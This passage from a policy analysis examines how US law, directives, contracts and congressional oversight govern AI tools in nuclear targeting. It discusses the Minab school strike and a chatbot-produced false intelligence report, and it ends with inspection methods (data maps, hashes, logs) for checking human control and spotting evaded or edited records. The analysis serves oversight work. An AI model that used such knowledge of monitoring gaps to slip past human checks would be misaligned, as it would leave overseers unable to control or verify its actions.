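Lawyers have another reason to read the ban narrowly if they think the broad reading is unconstitutional. Courts prefer an interpretation that avoids a constitutional conflict, and executive branch lawyers follow the same principle, often applying it broadly. A president can also announce the narrow reading in a statement when signing the law. Presidents of both parties have issued such statements for defence acts, saying that they will apply certain sections consistently with their powers as commander in chief.

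The Constitution gives the president command of the armed forces. It gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and fund the forces, and to make rules for their "government and regulation". It does not mention war plans, so both the president and Congress claim authority over them.

Presidents can argue that choosing what to attack, and how, is the core of command. Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in 1866, in a separate opinion in *Ex parte Milligan*, that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". By this reasoning, a nuclear war plan is a campaign plan that officers write before the war. In May 2011, the Obama White House objected to a section of a House defence bill that would have restricted changes to nuclear employment strategy. It said the section appeared to encroach on the president's authority to set nuclear employment policy,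 which presidents of both parties had exercised throughout the nuclear age. Congress dropped the restriction and required reports on changes instead.

The case for congressional authority starts with funding, since the arsenal exists only because Congress pays for it. Recent defence acts have repeatedly barred the Pentagon from spending money to lower the alert level of intercontinental missiles, which directly restricts military operations. Case law also supports Congress. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship on the president's orders, because Congress had authorised a narrower kind of seizure. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the 1952 steel seizure case that presidential power is "at its lowest ebb" when a president acts against the will of Congress. A president can still win in that situation, as one did in 2015, but that case concerned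 the recognition of foreign governments, not military command.

Congress probably has the better argument when it regulates tools and staff procedure, but its position weakens as a rule comes closer to dictating what the president may order. A ban on machine launch decisions is the easiest to defend because it keeps the decision with the president. A law forbidding strikes on certain cities would be much harder to defend.

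Gillibrand's ban falls in between. It lets the president strike any target and limits only how the staff finds it. But a president in a crisis might order STRATCOM to produce an option with its fastest tools. If the ban covered those tools, it would conflict with a wartime order, and government lawyers would very likely advise that the order prevails. No court appears to have ruled on a law of this kind.

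### From the president's guidance to a planner's checklist

Once lawyers have settled what the ban means, it has to be written into an order. The president and the secretary of defense issue guidance, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turns into instructions for the planners at STRATCOM. These instructions appear in a classified nuclear supplement to the military's main planning document, and STRATCOM writes its internal procedures to match.

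A ban gains force when it is written into classified orders, because civilian reviewers check plans against those orders and an officer who ignored the ban would be disobeying an order, not just overlooking a statute. The easiest way to weaken the ban is to leave its specific terms out of the orders. If they require only that planning comply with applicable law, each lower office has to work out what that means for its own software, and most will assume that someone senior has already checked.

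The Pentagon is rewriting the top of this chain. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that the department decided early in 2026 to hold a "nuclear strategy review" in place of a formal Nuclear Posture Review. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, leads it. According to Newsbomb's *Washington Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's reporting, Colby said the review focuses on the president's guidance, the secretary's guidance and authorities, and the responsibilities of STRATCOM's commander. The review would be a convenient time to add an instruction on AI.

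Public accounts of the review discuss tactical weapons and regional war and do not mention AI, but the review may still affect AI's use in planning. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that Colby wants "rationally employable, limited options". Adding limited options means writing more plans, each with its own targets, weapons and timing. This would give the same planners more work and strengthen the case for software that drafts options. By law, the president must give Congress a summary of changes to the employment guidance 60 days before they take effect, but the Arms Control Association (2026) warns that the summary may be muted.

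The Joint Staff's documents can change with even less notice. In April 2026 the military approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures American forces use to decide what to fire at. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter contrasts these with current systems, in which a human initiates the action. The Pentagon has not released the new edition, although it is unclassified and earlier editions appeared online. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions".

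The chapter describes a possible future, and there is no sign that it changes nuclear procedure. But it suggests how "human control" could come to mean watching an action rather than starting it, in a publication that few members of Congress would think to request.

The rule eventually reaches planners as an item on a checklist. An item requiring them to record why each site was left off the target list would change their daily work, but one requiring a planner to approve the final list would not, because someone already approves it.

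### Whether the 2022 pledge still stands

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review pledged to keep a human in the loop for actions that inform or carry out the president's nuclear decisions. No later review has replaced it, and Cotton repeated the pledge under the new administration. According to Liang, Colby and Correll said in August 2026 that declaratory policy would not change. That term refers to the conditions under which the United States would use nuclear weapons, so their statement doesn't settle who or what may prepare the decision.

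So the sentence stands in the sense that nobody has publicly withdrawn it, though the current administration can depart from it without announcing anything.

A firmer version of the promise was almost certainly rescinded in 2026. In October 2024 the Biden White House issued National Security Memorandum 25 on AI, with a framework that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop for those same nuclear actions. The framework was an order to agencies, whereas the posture review was a declaration. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", a description that fits the framework.

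NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. It requires commanders to remain responsible and accountable for the lawful use of AI, and it called for a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain a nuclear rule. The drafters may have thought the old prohibition too obvious to repeat, or may have dropped it along with everything else from the previous administration. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The removal of the nuclear prohibition has attracted much less attention than these civil liberties concerns.

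### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which took its present form in January 2023, requires that people who command or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The department never defines "appropriate", but it does require that trained operators be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. Relevant personnel must also be able to audit the technology.

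None of this requires a person to approve each shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites the congressional analyst Kelley Sayler, who reads the phrase as calling for broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander could assess an area and decide to send in a weapon that finds its own targets. Michael Horowitz, the official whose office worked on the directive's 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

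Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. Yet the directive explains how to get approval for weapons that work "without further intervention by an operator".

The directive constrains weapons programs through its approval process. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Each time, they must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has chosen, are exempt from this review, as are some defensive systems.

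The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The human judgment rule still applies after a waiver, but the senior officials do not have to confirm that the weapon satisfies it. Congress now receives notice of such waivers.

The directive almost certainly does not cover STRATCOM's planning software. It excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", and a ranking program is not a weapon under the directive, just as it is not under the Markey-Lieu bill. The directive has no exception for nuclear arms, so a nuclear cruise missile that picked its own target would need approval, but software that picked a missile's target months in advance would not. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, and acknowledges that this would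 need a new definition.

### The rewrite due in September 2026

NSPM-11 gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the public cannot tell whether the rewrite is late or finished but unreleased, or whether it covers nuclear uses. Members of Congress may know more. Basumallik and colleagues note that an earlier defence act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

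The memorandum's instructions leave a lot of room for interpretation. The update is meant to make the adoption of AI "deliberate", and the systems must "respect the chain of command", but the word "judgment" does not appear in the memorandum. If a commander has lawfully ordered everyone to accept a system's output, the system can meet the chain-of-command requirement and still leave its operator nothing to judge.

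In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for a smaller revision that would update the existing definitions. The important change for nuclear planning would be to the definition of a weapon system or the list of exclusions. If the Pentagon brought targeting software under the directive, senior officials would have to approve some of it before use. Loosening only the rules for drones would not change the work of STRATCOM's planners.

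### Requirements and safety certification

A policy reaches engineers through the documents they build and test against. ExecutiveGov describes a new Pentagon instruction on systems that must keep working after chemical, biological or nuclear attack. It requires programmes to write survivability into their capability documents, engineering plans and test strategies. A similar instruction on nuclear planning could require software to show planners the sites it had excluded and to log who reviewed them.

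Looser guidance often doesn't make it into project requirements. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. They were supposed to follow six principles for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles were in a memo and not a department instruction. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

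Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and nothing indicates that any was nuclear. They are still some of the best public evidence on how programme offices apply a principle set by Pentagon leaders. A statute would have more authority than a memo, but the same understaffed offices would have to explain it.

Nuclear weapons systems must also pass safety certification. The Pentagon requires positive measures against accidental or unauthorised arming and launch, and the armed services examine hardware and software before connecting them to a weapon. The Air Force has separate safety criteria for nuclear software and requires an independent analysis of the most critical code. Uncertified components are kept off the system, regardless of their sponsors' view of the law.

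Certification may keep AI away from launch equipment more effectively than any of the bills. Examiners approve a particular version of a program after studying how it behaves, a process that suits a large model very badly if its maker revises it every few weeks. But examiners check whether software could cause an accident or an unauthorised launch, not whether a planner thought hard about site 251. A ranking tool that never connects to a weapon may also escape the strictest examination, though the detailed rules are secret.

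AI can also write a system's code without running in the finished system. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 covers programmers who use AI to write code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that people must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and that programmes must keep a record of the models and versions they used. Gillibrand's ban would probably not apply to a targeting program partly written by AI if no AI chose targets when the program ran, but investigators could at least use the record to decide where to look.

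### Contracts and "any lawful use"

The last document in the chain is often a contract, since private companies make the most capable models. Until recently, a supplier could set its own limits. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, the Arms Control Association reports. In his AI strategy memo of the same date, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, which soon led to a public dispute.

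NSPM-11 took this further in June. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits, with exceptions of up to a year. In a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

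The military has a good reason for the rule in nuclear work, because a supplier that could switch off a planning tool during a crisis, or change its behaviour with an overnight update, would endanger the "always" side of nuclear command. The rule also removes an independent party's power to refuse, but that power was never a strong safeguard for nuclear planning, since a supplier would rarely know how STRATCOM used its model on a classified network.

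The new contracts make the wording of statutes more important. If a supplier must accept any lawful use, only the law limits how its AI is used. If Congress prohibited the use of AI for nuclear target selection, the contract would no longer cover that use, and nobody would have to renegotiate it. A statement of policy such as Section 1638 would not have this effect, because it makes nothing unlawful. It is less clear whether a use that breached only an internal directive would count as "lawful", and the Pentagon could amend the directive anyway.

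Congress could also require contracts to include clauses on logs, fixed model versions and a named official who accepts each nuclear use of the model. These clauses would work best in a contract written for nuclear planning, because under a general agreement for "decision support" the department might add the nuclear task later in a classified order that few of the supplier's staff could read.

### Copying a policy or stopping a use

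Most current proposals would write existing policy into law. The Senate committee's text repeats the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and its launch ban matches what commanders already promise. In *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI*, Becca Wasser of Bloomberg Economics told Defense One that Gillibrand's bill was also in many respects "codifying" long-standing norms.

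A law that copies existing policy changes little at first, but it can still add new duties. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate text would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that the systems work as intended. That office may struggle because the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Copying also preserves any vague terms in the policy, so if Congress enacts "appropriate" without defining it, the Pentagon will continue to decide what it means.

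The effect of Gillibrand's targeting ban depends on what "selection" means. If it includes ranking and excluding sites, STRATCOM might have to switch off a tool, rebuild it or assign more people to review its results. If it means only final approval, the ban describes what officers already do. Lawyers could settle the meaning in advice that the public never sees, which is a strong reason to define the word in the statute.

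Even so, a law that only copies policy makes the policy harder to reverse. The 2024 policy that prohibited removing the human from nuclear decisions lasted about 19 months before a president cancelled it with one line of a memorandum. Section 1638 survived because only Congress can repeal it. If Congress had written that section as a prohibition in 2024, when it matched existing policy and would not have required the military to change anything, the ban would still be in force.

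## Giving overseers sight of secret systems

If government lawyers decide in secret that a ban on "the selection of targets" does not cover a ranking tool, nobody outside the executive branch can object until they learn that the tool exists. The people best placed to learn of it are members of Congress, their staff, auditors and inspectors general. Many of them are eligible to see top secret material, but an official must also agree that they need to know the particular secret. For nuclear planning, that official usually works in the Pentagon.

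### Which committees can ask

*How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* (Garamendi, 2026) describes how the House divides oversight of nuclear weapons among several committees. The Armed Services Committee handles nuclear command and control, posture and employment, so it would oversee a planning tool at STRATCOM. One appropriations subcommittee funds the Pentagon's missiles and command networks, and another funds warheads through the Department of Energy. The intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies.

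Software can easily span several committees' jurisdictions. Suppose an intelligence agency's model finds candidate sites in satellite images, STRATCOM's program ranks them, and a commercial language model drafts the summary. The intelligence committees might know about the image model and the armed services committees about the ranking program. The language model might appear only in a department-wide contract for office software. No committee would necessarily see how the three systems work together.

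Garamendi, a Democratic congressman, blames Congress's deference to the Pentagon more than its lack of access. The estimated cost of Sentinel, the new intercontinental missile, rose from $77.7 billion to $140.9 billion, and Garamendi complains that Congress failed to hold hearings on the programme's troubles. Committees that do not press the Pentagon about a public overrun will probably not press it about secret software either, so better access would solve only part of the problem.

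### Programmes that only a few members know about

The Pentagon keeps some of its most sensitive work in special access programmes, which restrict access more tightly than the ordinary rules for secret and top secret material. Under section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, it must notify Congress's armed services and appropriations committees and then wait 30 days before starting one. An Air Force instruction quoted by the Federation of American Scientists gives members of these committees access to all such programmes except "a limited number of programs judged to be of extreme sensitivity", known as waived programmes.

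The secretary of defense can leave information about these out of the reports to the committees and give it only to the chair and the senior minority member of each. Counting the defence subcommittees, at most 12 of the 535 members of Congress receive it. These members can ask questions, but may have no aide with both the access and the technical knowledge to suggest good ones.

The notice rule would miss many AI tools. It applies when a programme starts, so the Pentagon could add a model to an existing programme without sending a notice. A ranking tool might also be ordinary classified software, outside any special access programme. Until 31 December 2021, the law also required a yearly report on each programme, with a brief description, milestones and costs, but overseers would have learned more from it about a planning system's cost than about its methods.

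In December 2021 Congress gave its defence committees a broader right. Under section 119a of the U.S. Code, neither the secretary nor the director of national intelligence may take any action that limits the committees' access to classified programmes within their jurisdiction. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a war plan is a document, not a programme, but that argument is much weaker for planning software, which is likely to have a budget, a contractor and support staff. Congress may therefore have a better legal claim to see the software than to see the targets it ranks.

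### How much of the war plan Congress has seen

In June 2000, more than half the Senate attended a classified briefing at which the commander of STRATCOM was supposed to explain the nuclear war plan. When senators asked for details of the targets, the briefers said first that they had not brought that information, then that some people in the room lacked the clearance, and then that only Senate leaders and members of the Armed Services Committee received it. Senators from both groups said they had never received it, Sen. Bob Kerrey recalled in a Senate floor speech, *Strategic Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2000).

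Kerrey, a former vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, kept asking to see the nuclear targeting plan. By October the Pentagon had offered six explanations, and Kerrey (2000) wrote to Defense Secretary William Cohen that a seventh would now be needed. Smalley (2000) reported in *Kerrey Rebuffed, Frustrated In Attempt To See Nuclear Targets Plan* that a Pentagon spokesman knew of no published guidelines on who could see the plan. Kerrey never received a reply, according to FAS's *Guidance on Nuclear Targeting is “Tightly Controlled”*.

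The letter to Cohen pointed out that members of Congress could read the president's directive on targeting but not the plan itself, so they could not tell whether the plan followed the directive. Members would have the same problem as Kerrey if they could read a rule on AI but couldn't find out which tools the planners use.

The Pentagon disclosed a little more after a House hearing in November 2011. James Miller, a senior official, said it had distributed fewer than 20 copies of the president's nuclear guidance within the department. He would not say how many people in Congress had seen any of it, only that such cases had been "quite limited and under restrictive terms". This implies that a few members and senior staff had read some of it. STRATCOM's commander added that only the most senior leaders had full access to the war plan.

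The requirement for 60-day notice of changes in employment guidance became law that December and is now section 491 of the U.S. Code. The president's report must describe the changes to strategy, plans and options, and their effects on the country's nuclear posture and its ability to deter. The secretary of defense must also brief the defence committees on strategy, plans and options by 15 March each year. Section 492b requires separate briefings on nuclear weapons until 1 January 2028.

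In the latest public example, President Biden reportedly issued new classified guidance in April 2024 and Congress received an unclassified summary in November, according to Mount and Kristensen's *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump* (2024). The delay of about seven months was not necessarily a breach, because the 60 days are counted back from the date the guidance takes effect, not forward from the date the president signs it. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) lists its cost as about $20,200, nearly all of it for labour.

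A new planning tool would probably not trigger a section 491 report, because software can change which sites reach the target list without changing the text of the strategy. The March briefing is a better opportunity to learn about such a tool. It covers plans, so a member could ask what software helped produce them, though the law does not specify how detailed the answer must be.

On the public evidence, Congress has seen outlines and summaries of the war plans, and a few people there have seen some of the guidance. Nothing public shows that any member has read the full list of targets, though closed briefings since 2012 may have gone further. Reading the list would not reveal much about AI anyway, because an AI tool would be part of the method for turning presidential guidance into targets and warheads. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) observed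 that very few people in Congress or the White House had ever read the war plan, and that even fewer understood this method.

Congress can also have trouble obtaining presidential orders. In 1992, congressional auditors found that none of the relevant committees regularly received national security directives, as FAS notes. The committees may likewise have to ask for the classified annex to NSPM-11.

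### Auditors, inspectors general and whistleblowers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has a legal right to most agency records. Some of its staff hold high-level security clearances, and in 2012 it published a short account of how the nuclear targeting process had changed since 1991. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Access to Executive Branch Information* lists GAO investigations, subpoenas and blocked nominations among the tools that can force officials to release documents they would rather withhold.

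GAO still depends heavily on agencies' cooperation. It can sue for records, except those about activities the president designates as foreign intelligence, but a lawsuit over nuclear planning would be slow and uncertain. It is better at finding out how offices follow a rule, as in its October survey of ten AI projects. A similar classified survey of nuclear planners would be useful, and a committee could ask GAO for one.

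The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department and can often get closer to a programme. But the secretary of defense may stop an audit that needs access to "sensitive operational plans", which certainly include nuclear war plans, if that is necessary for national security. The inspector general must then notify committees in Congress within 30 days, so they would at least learn that the secretary had blocked an audit. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025, which may make successors more cautious about attempting such audits.

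A planner who thinks a tool is illegal can also report it. The law protects service members who make lawful communications to Congress or an inspector general. To be lawful, a disclosure of classified details must go only to people with the right clearance and a need to know. A 1998 law sets deadlines for handling urgent complaints from employees of intelligence agencies. An inspector general has 14 days to judge whether the complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Most of STRATCOM's planners probably do not work for an intelligence agency, so they could not rely on those deadlines.

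The practical difficulties are probably worse than the legal ones. If only 20 people use a tool, a commander can often guess who complained. A planner may also have read a legal opinion that the tool is allowed, and would then need unusual confidence to call it a breach.

### What the AI reporting laws would reveal

Since 2023 Congress has enacted several reporting requirements specifically for AI and autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues describe these requirements, and the table compares them with Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656. It also shows whether each measure would reveal the hypothetical STRATCOM tool that ranks 1,000 sites.

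| Rule | What triggers it | When Congress hears | Would it reveal the ranking tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 act | A change to Directive 3000.09 | Briefing within 30 days | No |
| FY2025 act | Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Yearly report until the end of 2029 | No |
| FY2026 act, Section 1061 | A waiver of the directive | Written notice within 30 days | No |
| FY2026 act, Section 1533 | Milestones in assessing the Pentagon's AI models | Briefing within 30 days of each major milestone | Probably not |
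| S. 4656 (proposed) | First operational deployment of a category of high-consequence AI | 15 days before, or up to 48 hours after in extraordinary circumstances | Perhaps |

The answers for the FY2024 and FY2025 acts and for Section 1061 are "no" because those duties depend on Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons and not planning software. For weapons, the duties are fairly good. A Section 1061 notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and it must explain why the Pentagon granted the waiver, what system it covers and how long it is expected to last. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), the notice also gives Congress some view of the department's legal analysis. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring a further notice when a waiver outlasts its expected term.

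Section 1533 looks more promising for nuclear planning because it covers AI models in general, but it requires assessments only of "major" systems. It directs a team of senior technology officials to write a standard assessment framework by June 2027, and the department must use the framework to assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. A system is major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and the definition excludes systems that serve only research or testing and have not entered operational use. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the team and the framework but doesn't mention the 500-person threshold.

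If 40 planners use the ranking tool, it falls below the 500-user threshold for assessment, while a chatbot that helps 500 clerks write emails must be assessed. Secrecy makes this worse because restricting access to a tool also keeps its number of users down. Basumallik and colleagues warn that only a few people might have access to some of the most powerful systems, in highly consequential uses.

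The Pentagon could still assess a small tool voluntarily. Section 1533 tells the team to set assessment levels according to the risk of each use and to create a process for approving uses, and nuclear targeting would rank high on any sensible scale of risk. The tool might also run on a commercial model that counts as major because thousands of people use it elsewhere in the department, but assessing that model as an office assistant would reveal little about how well it ranks missile sites. Kraus doubts that the department will apply the framework cautiously, since its AI strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove obstacles to adoption. Congress could close the gap by adding a few words to the definition to cover any system for nuclear planning or command, regardless of the number of users.

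S. 4656, a U.S. Senate bill, bases its notice requirement on risk instead of the number of users. The notice to the armed services committees must describe the application, its mission, its testing and its safeguards, and identify the people accountable for it. The 15-day notice period is half the waiting period for a new special access programme, but it comes before the tool is in use, whereas a notice under Section 1061 can arrive a month after a waiver.

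The bill's wording would leave some tools outside the notice requirement. It requires notice of the first deployment of a "category" of application, so another ranking tool, or a new model inside the first one, might not require notice. Neither might a tool already in use when the bill became law. The bill also defines operational deployment as use in a military mission, contingency or "real-world military activity", and a lawyer could argue that peacetime planning is none of these. That argument is fairly weak, since STRATCOM treats deterrence as a daily mission, but the drafters could prevent it by adding planning to the definition.

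The 48-hour exception is reasonable for a tool that troops urgently need in a conventional war, but it makes less sense for nuclear options because a notice two days later could arrive after a nuclear war. The notice would mainly be useful if the crisis ended peacefully, when Congress could ask why STRATCOM had switched on an unreported tool.

Overseers can also learn from reports of failures. S. 4656 would require the Pentagon to tell the committees about certain AI incidents within seven days. The bill's list focuses on theft, tampering and dangerous behaviour by a model, so it might not cover a tool that worked as designed but ranked a school as if it were a bunker. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create an incident reporting programme within the Pentagon and require its guidelines on AI in planning to cover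 auditing.

### What outsiders learned about Minab

The strike on the school in Minab is a useful test because so much else about it became public. In March 2026, 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth asking what role AI had played in "selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations" during the campaign, and which tools from the software company Palantir the planners had used, according to The National's *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026). Forty-six Democratic senators sent a similar letter demanding a swift investigation.

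The signatories were in the minority, so nobody was obliged to answer their letter. Four months later, lawmakers were still asking for the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN found that the military had also delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

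The fullest account came in September from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg about the internal inquiry. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Palantir's Maven Smart System had helped staff cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and nobody from the teams that assess civilian harm had reviewed the site.

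Some officers had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Both accounts may be accurate. If Maven was never designed to catch outdated records, the officers relied on a check that did not exist.

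Outside weapons analysts identified the missile from its fragments as an American Tomahawk, and satellite images showed the school's walls and playground, but outsiders could not find out what Maven had displayed. Maven might have proposed the site, moved it up a list or repeated an old label, and each would be a different kind of failure. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* correctly concludes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, although some members of Congress may have learned more in private.

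Outsiders would have far less evidence of a mistake in nuclear planning. A wrong entry on a target list leaves no crater or missile fragments, and it could stay there for years. If 166 members of Congress could not get a public answer about a widely known strike, they are unlikely to get one about a tool they have never heard of.

### The minimum an overseer needs

An overseer can check a good deal without seeing any targets. The most useful document would be an inventory of every AI system that nuclear planners use. For the ranking tool, an entry would need to give:

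- **Function:** what the tool does, in enough detail to show that it drops sites as well as putting them in order.
- **Version:** which model it runs on, what data it draws on, and when either changed.
- **Users:** which offices use it, how many people that is, and which official answers for it.
- **Tests:** who tested it, on what task, and how often it was wrong.
- **Waivers:** any exception from the rules, with the legal opinion behind it.

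The description of the function has to be specific. A committee would learn almost nothing from "decision support", but "ranks 1,000 sites and forwards 250" would lead it to ask about the other 750. Versions matter because software changes after an accident. Palantir has since added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, so an investigator who examined it today would see a different product from the one used on 28 February.

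The notice in S. 4656 would cover about half of this list. It would include the tool's purpose, tests and accountable officials, but the bill does not expressly require it to report model versions, numbers of users or waivers.

The Pentagon could fairly object that a complete inventory would help a foreign spy decide which systems to attack. That is a good reason to classify the inventory and have committee members and a few technically trained staff read it in a secure room, but a weaker reason to withhold it from them, because it would contain no targets, warhead numbers or launch procedures. For waived programmes, the full committees could receive a count of AI tools while their leaders read the entries.

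The offices that fill in an inventory may also leave systems out, such as an old optimisation program that nobody there thinks of as AI. GAO could look for such omissions by comparing the inventory with contracts, software licences and the list of programs installed on STRATCOM's planning network.

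## Testing whether people really make the decision

Suppose an inspector has the right clearance, a complete inventory of AI tools and permission to spend several weeks with STRATCOM's planners. One tool on the inventory ranks 1,000 possible sites and forwards 250 to the planners. The planners choose 200 of those as targets, and an officer signs the final list. The law requires people, not AI, to select the targets.

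The signature shows that a human was in the loop, but people can sign a list without reading it. Even an officer who reads all 250 files carefully won't notice a mistake among the 750 that the officer never received. The inspector therefore has to find out what the software did and then, with more difficulty, what people did with its output.

### Where AI output enters

The inspector would start by mapping how data reaches the target list, including every source of information, every program that handles it and every point where a person can change it. At each step, the inspector would ask whether a model wrote, filtered or ordered the material. The ranking tool is an obvious example, but models may also be used earlier, such as in software that labels buildings in satellite images. The warning system would need a separate map, which might include a use that Agahi describes, comparing the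 heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

Such a map could miss incidents like one in spring 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, CNN) describes how the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. An intelligence report had wrongly stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

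An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, a summary of the CNN story, two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

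The account depends on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

The analyst's second use of AI is more worrying for an inspector than the first, because a report in the standard format looks like every other report, while anyone who sees a chatbot's answer on a screen knows where it came from. If such a report reached nuclear planners, the data map would list it as intelligence from a military command. A ban on using AI to select nuclear targets would probably not cover the analyst, because the analyst did not select any targets.

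Text of this kind may be common. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that more than 1.3 million defence personnel have used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that officials told CNN the government has no single set of standards for verifying what such systems produce.

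The inspector could sample the intelligence reports behind the target list, question the people who wrote them, and compare the text with any chatbot records the network keeps. A duty to label AI-written passages would make this easier, though it would depend on analysts' honesty. Even then, the map can prove that AI enters at certain points but can't rule out others.

### Versions and logs

The inspector would next check that STRATCOM is running the software that officials approved. The usual method is to compare cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character of that file. If the installed model's hash matches the one on the approved list, the installed model is, for all practical purposes, the approved one.

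Much of the tool's behaviour may depend on other files, though. Someone could change a setting so that the tool forwarded 150 sites instead of 250, or connect it to a different database, and the model's hash would still match. The approved list therefore also needs hashes for the settings and instructions, and a record of the data. Even a complete match proves only that planners are using the approved version, which gives little assurance if the original tests were poor.

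Logs record when the tool ran, what it forwarded, who opened which file and what they changed. They are much better evidence of a breach than of compliance. If the law requires a person to review every excluded site, and the logs show that nobody opened any of the 750 files before the officer signed, the inspector has a strong case. But a file can be open without anyone reading it, so a record of opened files doesn't prove that planners reviewed them. Logs can also miss work that planners did on paper or by telephone, so the inspector would have to ask about gaps before treating them as violations.

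The inspector should also find out who can edit the logs. If the office that uses the tool can delete entries, a log that shows no problems is weak evidence that there were none. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft NDAA would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help an inspector notice the same fault in several programmes, if their offices reported it.

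### Planning again without the AI

Neither hashes nor logs show whether the software changed the result. To test that, the inspector could ask people to redo an old planning case without the ranking tool.

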